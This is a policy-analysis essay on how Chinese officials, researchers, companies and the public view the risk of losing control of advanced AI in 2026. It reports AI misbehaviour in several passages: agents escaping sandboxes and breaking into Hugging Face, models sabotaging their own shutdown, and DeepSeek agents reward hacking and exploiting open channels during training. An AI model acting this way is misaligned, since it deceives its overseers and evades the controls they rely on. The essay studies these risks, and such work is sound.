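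Xi was clearer when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that AI should "always remain under human control", which is much harder to read as a demand for national sovereignty than the older word "controllable". He told the authorities to pay close attention to risks in the technology itself and from its use. He also compared AI to a horse that can gallop a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily.

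Even so, safety was only one of the four points in the speech. According to Zhong, the others were open innovation, exchange between civilisations and global governance. The *Qiushi* website commentary on the horse lists biased algorithms, narrow information diets and data abuse as examples of emerging risks, but has no example of a machine escaping control. A local official who learned of the speech only from that commentary could reasonably conclude that Xi was worried about present-day harms.

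TC260 chose the stronger reading. Two months later, in the section of version 3.0 on preventing loss of control, it repeated Xi's phrase and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Zhong had used almost the same words in July. Chinese institutions commonly repeat a leader's formula, so the three texts shouldn't be counted as independent judgments that the danger is serious. The repetition does mean that officials who want to work on loss of control can now cite Xi.

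### Rules for AI agents

Officials have gone furthest in governing AI agents, because companies already sell them and their failures are easier to describe than those of a superintelligence. The May 2026 guidelines, which list "operational loss of control" as a risk, also say users should know what an agent has decided on its own and should make the final decision. Under the guidelines, developers should protect agents against poisoned data and manipulated algorithms, and most of these measures would be sensible even if no AI ever sought power.

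The technical work behind such rules has a similar emphasis. In the spring of 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on agents that identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) found that the report dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. The report also included limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which the newsletter took as a sign of some concern about losing control.

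By September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, was calling for particular vigilance about more dramatic failures, in which frontier models bypass sandboxes, get round safety limits and attack real systems outside. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* quotes her, along with Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, who said the mandatory standard that officials are drafting for agents would be the first of its kind in the world.

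### How CAICT and the security minister rank the dangers

Parts of the state differ in how much weight they give loss of control. In November 2025 CAICT published a report that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over AGI "medium-low priority" because, although the harm would be very severe, it was unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. It gave medium priority to data leaks by chatbots in certain industries, which it rated as less serious but likely.

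This is a defensible way to divide a regulator's time, but it works less well for a disaster that leaves no chance to try again, because officials who wait until the danger is likely may have too little time to prepare. CAICT partly addressed this problem by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation. CAICT also made its ranking before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents involved were not AGI, but by CAICT's own criteria, a real-world escape is a reason to raise the estimated likelihood.

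CAICT's testing has followed its priorities. Along with the report, it released results for 15 open-source coding models, rating nine medium risk and two high risk. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT was looking for faulty code and help with cyberattacks. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, noticed that CAICT's regular safety benchmark had narrowed. The first version, in April 2024, included tests for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity". The update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, models' tendency to make things up.

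Chen Yixin, the state security minister, has different fears. His essay appeared on 13 September 2026 in a magazine that the CAC manages, one day before the release of version 3.0. UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, a Taiwanese report, lists his six threats in order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and wage "cognitive warfare".
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more automatic.
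3. Foreign spies collect secrets and personal data on a larger scale.
4. Countries with a lead in AI restrict technology and monopolise standards.
5. The technology outpaces laws and ethical rules.
6. AI changes the way armies fight.

In the first three, people use AI against China. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* points out that the essay does not mention human extinction. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) adds that Chen ignored calls for slower development from American AI companies, which state media were about to attack. Chen's first remedy was the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and data.

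Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, reads the essay as a statement of policy. In World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, which draws on the New York Times, he says that Beijing treats AI security as a contest with adversaries rather than a shared humanitarian task. That describes Chen's essay fairly, but the essay is too little evidence for a claim about the whole government. Chen's ministry catches spies, so one would expect him to write about hostile foreigners. He also asked for a platform to monitor AI risks and for better early warning, which TC260 wants for its own reasons. Officials could use the same equipment to look for foreign propaganda and for AI agents that have escaped human control.

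TC260 shares some of Chen's suspicions. In version 3.0 it lists export controls by "individual countries" among the inherent safety risks of AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. The same chapter covers models that refuse to shut down, and TC260 treats both as ways China could lose command of a technology it depends on.

### The *Qiushi* warning of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is less precise than the English one. Some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

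Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A more cautious reading is that the article reflects the journal's own view and policy has not changed. The article does not call for slower AI development. That fits both readings, because Xi's position already combines fear of losing control with support for rapid development.

Knowing who wrote the November warning would help to settle the matter, since *Qiushi* prints texts of very different standing. In its tenth issue of 2026, Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, signed an article on competition in AI, which readers could take as the view of a senior official. In July the journal ran *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans* under the pen name Wen Ping, from which readers can infer only that the editors approved of it. jacquesthibs's summary of the November warning attributes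 it to the journal and names no author. If the warning was an editorial or appeared under a pen name, it is good evidence of what the Party's theorists may now say in public, but weaker evidence of what ministries will do.

Party and state outlets had published both warnings and reassurances that year. In February, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview in which Zeng Yi argued for putting safety first, with a note that the views were not necessarily the paper's own. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscript* that panic about machines replacing humans came from ignorance of the technology and could lead to strategic misjudgment. Yang regards AI as a tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own. That view does not rebut Zhong's argument that an agent can do serious damage without any will of its own.

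The ideas in the *Qiushi* article were already familiar to Chinese officials. Two months earlier, TC260 had written about models that improve themselves and asked for prompt measures against risks to human survival. The outlet's standing was new, and Sheehan has a point that this matters, because an idea from a technical committee had reached the Party's main journal of theory. One article is still too little to prove a change of policy. It came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may also have had foreign readers in mind. Similar language in a leader's speech or a Party decision, or new duties for companies, would be better evidence.

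### Binding duties, enforcement and money

One test of officials' sincerity is what the state requires of companies and what it spends. Measures that deal more directly with runaway AI tend to have less legal force.

| Measure | Legal force | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | None | Describes the danger and suggests remedies |
| Agent guidelines (May 2026) | Joint policy of three agencies | Intervention, recovery and the user's final say |
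| National standard for agent safety | Mandatory once complete, still in drafting | Depends on the final text |
| AI ethics review measures (April 2026) | Binding | Ethics committees review projects before they start |
| Rules on AI companions (in force since July 2026) | Binding | Little: they protect users, especially children |
| Power to suspend dangerous AI | None, a scholar's proposal | Would let the State Council halt development |

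The ethics measures come from the industry ministry and nine other bodies, and they apply to universities and research institutes as well as companies. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An institution may hand its reviews to an outside centre, but the same centre cannot do both reviews of a project. How strict the measures will be depends on supporting standards that CAICT and another institute plan to write.

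The rules on AI companions are a small example of officials relaxing a safety duty that would have been expensive to meet. The draft required a human to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user talked of suicide. Companies would have found this hard to do at scale, and the final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. Officials strengthened the protection of children at the same time, so they did not simply give in to industry.

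The official position is weakest on emergency powers. TC260 calls for emergency response, but someone must have the authority to order a halt. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led the drafting of one of the model AI laws, wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether China needs a general AI law. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against passing one now because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

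Sheehan and Singer note that the binding rules still deal mainly with other risks, above all politically sensitive content. By October 2025, officials had completed some of the standards planned after version 1.0, and these covered labelling AI-generated content. Regulators also say that testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technical support centre, told CNR in September 2026 that China urgently needed routine professional testing of safety guardrails, along with tests for contaminated training data and for back doors in open-source components. Li's three layers of checks can't be very effective without routine guardrail tests.

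Spending is harder to trace, but in version 3.0 TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" of AI governance. The *Qiushi* website commentary on Xi's speech gives figures for spreading the technology abroad, including 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. It gives no figure for research on keeping AI under control. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to the opportunities of development than to its risks, in both practice and rhetoric.

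Chinese regulators may be dealing first with harms that have already happened, as CAICT recommends in its ranking, and leaving the rest to advisory documents until the evidence is stronger. That is a simpler explanation than the cynical one, that the warnings are for show. The Party also has a selfish reason to take the danger seriously, because an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. That makes the fear credible, though it doesn't show how much growth the Party would give up to prevent the danger.

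The mandatory standard for agents will be better evidence of how seriously officials take these risks than another speech. If it covers only identities and permissions, a company could comply without checking whether its agent resists an order to shut down.

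## Those who doubt the danger, and how many share the worry

Chinese critics of AI alarm make three independent arguments. Some admit the danger but want to restrict only the few systems that could go beyond what they were designed to do. Others think today's models are too limited to escape human control, and would rather deal with harms people already suffer. The most political critics suspect American companies and officials of using the danger to hold China back.

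### Development first, with limits on exceptional systems

Gao Wen argued for narrow restrictions at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. Gao directs the Peng Cheng laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, had published essays saying that they were uneasy about the speed of AI progress and that their companies had slowed some of their own work. Gao responded that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which cites the South China Morning Post. He said that regulators should not hold the technology back over any single worry and should focus on making it trustworthy. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals.

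This position is reasonable if dangerous systems are rare. A general slowdown would delay every use of better models, including in hospitals and factories, to prevent something that only a few systems could do. A narrow rule would leave other systems alone and give regulators something specific to look for, whereas a general fear of AI could justify restricting almost anything.

Gao's exceptions are close to the machine he worried about in 2021, when he put his name to the article predicting that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe by default, so he has not obviously changed his mind about the danger. But the article also explained that regulators might fail to recognise such a machine because it could behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. Xue Lan, who chaired the Hong Kong panel, similarly warned that leading companies may not know in advance when a model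 will cross the limits they have set. If he is right, a regulator applying Gao's rule might identify the dangerous system only after it had exceeded its design.

The rule also doesn't cover a system that a laboratory deliberately builds to design its own successors, because that system would be working as intended, with its original goals intact. Panellists agreed that the industry already has to deal with recursive self-improvement. DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* ("Chinese experts opposed OpenAI's and Anthropic's call to slow AI") says Xue told the forum that the process had begun. Even so, he favoured continuous attention to how models behave over a slowdown.

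Amodei's November essay was partly about the same systems. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies deploy new capabilities, and powers for an American safety body to block unsafe jumps. So Gao and Amodei are closer on which systems to fear than on what to do before anyone knows whether a particular system is dangerous. Amodei would make every frontier developer wait, while Gao would let developers continue unless there was a specific reason to stop them.

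Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should decide how fast AI develops, not company chiefs with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, in which engineers keep innovating under strict safety rules, and said that AI was a system people had built and not an uncontrollable force of nature. He also called for mandatory incident reporting.

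Gong's comparison with aviation supports more regulation than his remark about market forces suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, and regulators can ground a whole fleet after a crash. Certifying a frontier model could easily take longer than Amodei's 60 to 90 days. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and correct the next design. AI developers could learn from incident reports in the same way, provided the early failures are small enough to survive.

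The speakers were scholars and advisers at a conference organised by three universities, though some headlines presented the remarks as the reply of China's "leaders". Gao's advisory post makes his opinion worth knowing, but he was not announcing government policy. Xinhua left the dispute out of its report on the forum. It quoted Shen Xiangyang, who chairs the host university's council, saying that the question for AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do. He wanted general principles turned into clear laws, responsibilities and operating standards.

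### Limited machines and nearer harms

Other sceptics doubt that today's models are anything like the machines in the warnings. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, explained the difference in a 2017 essay by comparing a parrot with a crow. A parrot can repeat human speech without knowing what it refers to. A crow that wants to eat a nut can drop it on a road for cars to crack, then learn to wait for the traffic to stop before collecting it. The crow has its own goal and works out how to reach it from a few observations. Zhu argues that systems that learn from huge quantities of data resemble the parrot, and that more data will not give them the crow's abilities.

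If he is right, much of the fear is misplaced. A machine with no goals of its own would have no reason to seek power, and people who warn about its ambitions would be mistaking fluent speech for a mind. Regulators could use their limited time and staff to help victims of deepfake fraud and people refused loans by biased algorithms. CAICT reasoned similarly in 2025 when it ranked loss of control over AGI below data leaks. Yang Jianlei blamed panic about machines on ignorance of the technology, and he went further than CAICT by treating the fear itself as a source of bad decisions.

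Business leaders have been sceptical for different reasons. In November 2023 Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said that developers would build their applications on a small number of large models, and that repeatedly developing new foundation models was "a tremendous waste of social resources". Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes him and describes this kind of scepticism as the prevailing consensus. But Li's objection was about money, and someone who agreed with him could still think that the best models are dangerous. Baidu also had its own large model to sell, so it would have benefited from having fewer competitors.

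Events in 2026 weakened the argument that present systems cannot do such things. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only a task, a set of tools and enough time, not desires of their own, like a crow's. TC260 has since listed models that sabotaged their own shutdown. Zhu could reply that none of this is general intelligence, and he may be right, but a system does not need general intelligence to escape a test and break into someone else's computers.

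The sceptics have a stronger case about the size of the danger. A break-in at a website is far less serious than mass death, and nobody has shown that the failures of 2026 will lead to harm on that scale. People who suffer from fraud or unfair algorithms today also deserve regulators' attention, whatever the forecasts. But addressing present harms conflicts less with preventing future ones than it seems to, because some of the same work does both. For example, a company that limits what its AI agents may access reduces the risk of a data leak this year and of an agent escaping later.

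### The suspicion that American alarm serves American interests

The suspicion of American motives became public in September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was developing so fast that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that companies should deliberately slow their own work so that safeguards and regulators could keep up. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the leading developers coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries then cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed slowing down.

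The Trump administration refused, saying the United States could not slow down while China did not. Beijing was no more receptive. Global Times, a nationalist Party newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" on 13 September. It said the real aim was to curb China through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", and to shut it out of global AI governance. A China Daily editorial the next day called the plan a "coordinated play" and compared the three American companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. According to CNA, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said at a press briefing that Monday that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance.

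Guo's statement was milder than the editorials. Faisal writes that the ministry dismissed the proposals as fearmongering designed to preserve American supremacy, but the accusation about supremacy came from the newspapers. Guo did not mention it in the words CNA quotes. He said all parties should jointly promote open and inclusive development of AI, which leaves China room to negotiate.

Qi (2026) reported a broader version of the accusation in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published by Global Times on 16 September. Chinese experts in the article said that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were both trying to contain China. They cited House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had said a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had said it was important to stay ahead of China. They warned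 that such thinking could split the world's AI supply chain.

Officials in Beijing have good reasons to doubt that Amodei's proposal for restraint is neutral. Companies that lead a race can slow down together without much risk to their position, especially if they also help write the rules for everyone behind them. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Amodei argued for strict controls in a January 2025 essay. A Chinese official who remembered that essay could fairly ask whether the controls would loosen if China agreed to slow down, or whether China would be giving up its one way of catching up.

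The suspicion is weaker as an explanation of everything Americans do. If supporting a slowdown and opposing one both count as containment, no American policy could be evidence against the theory. Amodei's plan started with American companies but also included global cooperation, so it did not leave China out altogether. He later said, in his November essay, that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down "at a real competitive cost". Six weeks is short, and both men are describing their own conduct, but a company that wanted only to keep its lead would have no need to delay its own work.

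Even if the suspicion is correct, AI could still be dangerous, because a company can profit from warning about a real danger as well as from exaggerating one. Judging the danger requires other evidence, such as tests of the models.

### What Beijing rejects and what it concedes

The September replies were insulting, but they also implicitly conceded that the danger is real. Global Times argued that excluding China from AI innovation would significantly increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". An editor who thought the danger imaginary would be unlikely to use it as a reason to include China. China Daily complained that a global safety framework without China was "not quite global", which objects more to China's exclusion than to having a framework. Official texts from that week, including version 3.0 of TC260's framework, made the same concession more directly.

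The Chinese replies therefore reject a slowdown that American companies design and supervise. They concede that people could lose control of advanced AI and that governments should prevent it, but not that AI is likely to cause human extinction, as some researchers at Anthropic fear. Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes the risks seriously but will not accept "the premise that its own progress is the problem". Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

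China also has some experience of slowing companies down. In 2023 Chinese developers delayed their chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and several major products came out after the rules took effect that August. This is only a partial precedent, because Amodei wants to slow the development of more capable models. The CAC delayed public release, and a laboratory can keep training a model that the public cannot use. Still, officials were willing to make companies wait for the government's own rules.

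Beijing has shown less interest in Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators. Chinese officials have not proposed placing outsiders inside AI companies, and rely instead on standards and outside testing. Beijing would find foreign evaluators even harder to accept, because the state security ministry already suspects foreigners of using AI to collect Chinese secrets.

In late November the Chinese newspaper Global Times attacked a New York Times opinion article that predicted a Chinese "A.I. freak-out". The article's American author argued that China would eventually panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, so researchers in the United States need not fear that a pause would give China the lead. Global Times replied that there was no freak-out "now or on the horizon", while repeating that AI must be secure and controllable. It was more worried that hawks in Washington would use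 the controversy to tighten restrictions on chip exports, and it concluded that China should work harder on its own chips and AI.

Schaefer thinks only a major security incident might lead Beijing to reconsider releasing open-weight models. Based on China's handling of COVID-19, she expects that officials would then restrict access and keep quiet about what had happened. China might therefore slow down without other countries learning why.

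### How many researchers share the worry

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many Chinese researchers share the fears of Zeng Yi or Andrew Yao, because most of the surveys are about something else. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, cites a survey that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published on 12 March 2023, and reports that most experts viewed the development of large language models negatively. This appears to be the survey that Zeng's Center for Long-term AI published as *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong Artificial Intelligence*.

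That title contains two questions with different implications. An expert who thinks strong AI is impossible has no reason to fear it, while one who thinks it possible but undesirable may fear it a great deal. Both views might sound "negative" in a summary. The Jamestown Foundation presents the result as evidence of doubt about the value of large models, but dislike of large models could equally come from worry about what they might do. The survey is also old, having appeared two days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Zeng is one of the scientists most alarmed by AI, so people who chose to answer his centre's questions may have been unusually interested in the risks of AI.

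International surveys use clearer questions but usually provide little information about China. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016 they asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 352 researchers replied. The median forecast was 28 years among those who had taken their first degree in China and 76 years among those who had taken it in the United States. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese-trained researchers were unworried because they thought such machines were impossibly distant. But many of them may have been working abroad, and researchers who expected such machines soon could have looked forward to them.

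A later survey by Grace's team shows how much the wording matters. In late 2023, 2,778 AI researchers from around the world answered questions for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 per cent. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10 per cent, even though one route to disaster cannot be more likely than disaster by any route. Different researchers answered the two versions, and the mention of control may have made a bad outcome easier to imagine. The medians combine answers from many countries, so they do not measure Chinese opinion, but they suggest that a slightly different question could halve or double the level of concern found in a Chinese survey.

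### Students and the public

The most useful survey of young Chinese people is one of 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, which Nick Corvino and a colleague at Peking University conducted in April 2024. Corvino published the results as *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. About 80 per cent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. About 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate it. Asked to compare possible causes of human extinction, the students ranked misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those people meant it to have) last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

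Students could put AI last in that comparison and still think it dangerous. A student who gave AI a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity, and every other cause a higher chance, would rank AI last but be at least as worried about it as the typical researcher in Grace's survey. The questions about benefits and regulation don't show how worried the students were either, because someone can expect AI to do good overall and still want protection from a small chance of disaster. The students came from two exceptional universities, where future officials and engineers are overrepresented, so their views may matter more than the average citizen's but should not be taken as typical of the public. They also answered before the agent incidents of 2026.

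Polls of the general public find even greater enthusiasm. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, which Stanford University's AI Index published in 2025, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. In a November 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman, 87 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans.

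Neither company asked whether AI might escape human control. Someone who thinks of a translation app or a delivery service when answering may be right to trust it and never have considered superintelligence. Ipsos also warns that its online samples in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. In Edelman's surveys, Chinese respondents report far more trust in most institutions, including business and government, than Americans do. Part of the gap over AI is therefore probably due to differences in how people answer questions about trust.

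Caution may also affect the answers. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) measured its effect on answers about the Communist Party in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* More than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Party when asked directly. The researchers also used a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so that nobody can tell which ones. Some people receive a list with the sensitive statement added, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows what share agree with it. Measured this way, support fell to between 50 and 70 per cent.

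Opinions about AI are much less sensitive than opinions about the Party, so the distortion is probably smaller. The students in Corvino's survey were also willing to name surveillance as their greatest concern about AI, which was not the most cautious answer. But the government promotes AI as a source of economic growth and says that the state should regulate it. Most of the students agreed with both positions, which could reflect either sincere belief or a wish to stay out of trouble.

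## What Chinese AI companies say and do about severe risks

The surveys leave out the people with the most direct influence over Chinese AI, the heads and chief scientists of the companies that build it. Several of them have said publicly that very capable AI is coming, that AI should help build better AI, and that engineers can manage the dangers. Before 2026, their companies published little about severe risks. In the second half of 2026, some began to delay models, weaken them, or have outsiders test them because of the harm the models might do.

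### Self-improvement as an engineering goal

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within his lifetime. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI a certainty and only a starting point at the company's Apsara cloud conference in September 2025. He said the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. Alibaba sells the computing power that such a project would need, so Wu had a commercial reason to promote that goal.

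Scientists from several companies discussed the same subject at AGI-Next, a forum in Beijing in January 2026. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that AI was already helping to improve itself. As an example, he said that Anthropic's model had written most of the code for the company's programming tool. He expected gradual change rather than a sudden leap.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, told the forum that he had asked his company's model, Kimi, whether it would keep developing AI that might threaten humanity. Kimi's answer was yes, because stopping would mean giving up on raising the upper limit of human civilisation. Yang agreed that developers should continue and control the risks as they go. A chatbot's answer is weak support for continuing to develop AI, but Yang did at least raise the question himself.

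Lin Junyang, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, sounded more worried. He was more afraid of what an AI system acting on its own initiative might do than of what it might say. He proposed giving it the right direction early, as parents do with a child.

The belief that engineers can manage the danger depends heavily on change being gradual, as Yao Shunyu expects, because the "leap" that TC260 described in 2025 would leave them little time to correct failures. None of the speakers offered a way to predict which would happen.

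Foreign observers sometimes say that Chinese developers expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. There is some support for this in *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview with Brian Tse of Concordia AI on the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host summarised Tse as saying that the Chinese AI community was less focused on AGI timelines or a self-improvement loop than on practical applications.

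Wu's speech is inconsistent with the claim, at least for Alibaba. In a technical blog on its Hy4 model, Tencent listed "model self-improvement" among the abilities in which Hy4 trailed the best closed systems (The News International, *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*). Tencent therefore regards the ability as worth having. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), takes self-improvement seriously enough to want countries to cooperate on it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes him saying that such cooperation would guarantee safety "for all the world".

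Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that China is further along in AI self-improvement than many in the West realise, according to an October 2026 column in Mint. She says they underestimate this work partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. That seems a better explanation than a settled disbelief in superintelligence, though a few speeches cannot establish what most company scientists think. Some executives also doubt that China faces the danger yet. Huawei's Eric Xu, for example, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough for it to arise.

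### Promises made in 2024

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside companies such as OpenAI and Google. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

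The Chinese signatories were slow to keep this promise. METR, the American testing organisation, compared the published frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, and none of the companies was Chinese.

A Chinese industry body organised a broader pledge that winter. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the "AI Safety Commitments" of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* names eight of them: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. The companies promised to:

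- pay for dedicated safety teams;
- test their models rigorously, including by attacking them as an opponent would;
- strengthen the security of their data;
- secure their software and hardware;
- be more open and allow outside oversight;
- advance research on frontier safety, especially for agents and robots.

Concordia AI called this the strongest collective position Chinese industry had yet taken. Nobody could enforce it, but CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing, and offered OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples.

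The Seoul text is more demanding because it puts more emphasis on thresholds. A company could keep all six of the Alliance's promises and still release a model that its own testers considered dangerous, because the promises don't specify what test result should stop a release.

There is little public evidence that developers have kept the pledge. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published safety reports for only about 31 of them (3.6 per cent). This measure is rough because the period begins well before the pledge and the count may include many small models that hardly need a report. Still, it suggests that the promise of openness had changed little by September 2026.

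### What DeepSeek found when it trained agents at scale

DeepSeek gave an unusually frank account of misbehaving agents in a paper about computer infrastructure. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which the company trains and tests its agents. The paper lists more than 130 authors, with Liang last. It was submitted on 19 September and had not yet gone through peer review.

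An agent learns to write software through reinforcement learning. It reads code, changes files, runs commands and checks whether the result works, and the training program rewards it for success. Each attempt takes place in a sandbox. According to *DeepSeek披露智能体训练平台 提升效率并降低失控风险*, a report on the paper by Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, one production unit of DSec runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, with more than 380,000 open at peak times. At that scale, a failure that occurs once in a million attempts would happen about three times a day.

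The paper, as quoted in English by Mint, calls the agents "untrustworthy". DeepSeek's engineers had seen agents look for answers through channels left open by accident, or wreck the environment they were working in. An agent could damage a file system or use so much computing power that it disrupted other tasks on the same machine. The engineers concluded that no single mechanism could prevent all such behaviour, and they added more monitoring to spot new problems.

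*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on one of DeepSeek's models, states that engineers "frequently" saw agents attempt reward hacking during training. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task, for example by finding a stored copy of the answer. The report also lists "the containment of misbehavior by increasingly capable agents" among the main limits on training at this scale.

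Engineers take similar precautions against any program that might misbehave, so "untrustworthy" does not imply that the agents are plotting. The V4.1-Flash report describes the crashes as unintentional. The same lapses would be harder to contain in a more capable agent, though. DeepSeek also has a business reason to contain them, because cheating ruins the training and crashes waste computing resources. A company would do this safety work even if it had no interest in preventing catastrophe, so the work is more likely to continue under competition. For the same reason, it may not extend to dangers that do not hurt the company during training.

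The paper also describes a modest form of self-improvement. People cannot build enough training environments by hand, so DeepSeek is having agents build them. Fan (2026), in *DeepSeek最新智能体论文* ("DeepSeek's latest paper on agents"), describes a loop in which agents build environments, new agents train in them, and the stronger agents then build more. The environments are checked before use, and the loop automates only one part of making a model. But five years earlier Chinese scientists were treating this as a step towards an intelligence explosion, and Huang and colleagues present it as normal production. If the agents that build the environments are also untrustworthy, someone has to make sure they do not leave shortcuts for the agents that train in them.

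### Delayed and weakened models

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

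During the delay, Zhipu worked with vetted security partners and reserved the most sensitive features for them. It also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. These steps are meant to let defenders fix flaws before criminals get the same tool. But two weeks is little time for volunteers who maintain open-source software to fix so many flaws, and many users install updates late.

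Zhipu's restriction was also temporary, and once the company had released the weights, it could no longer choose who used them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

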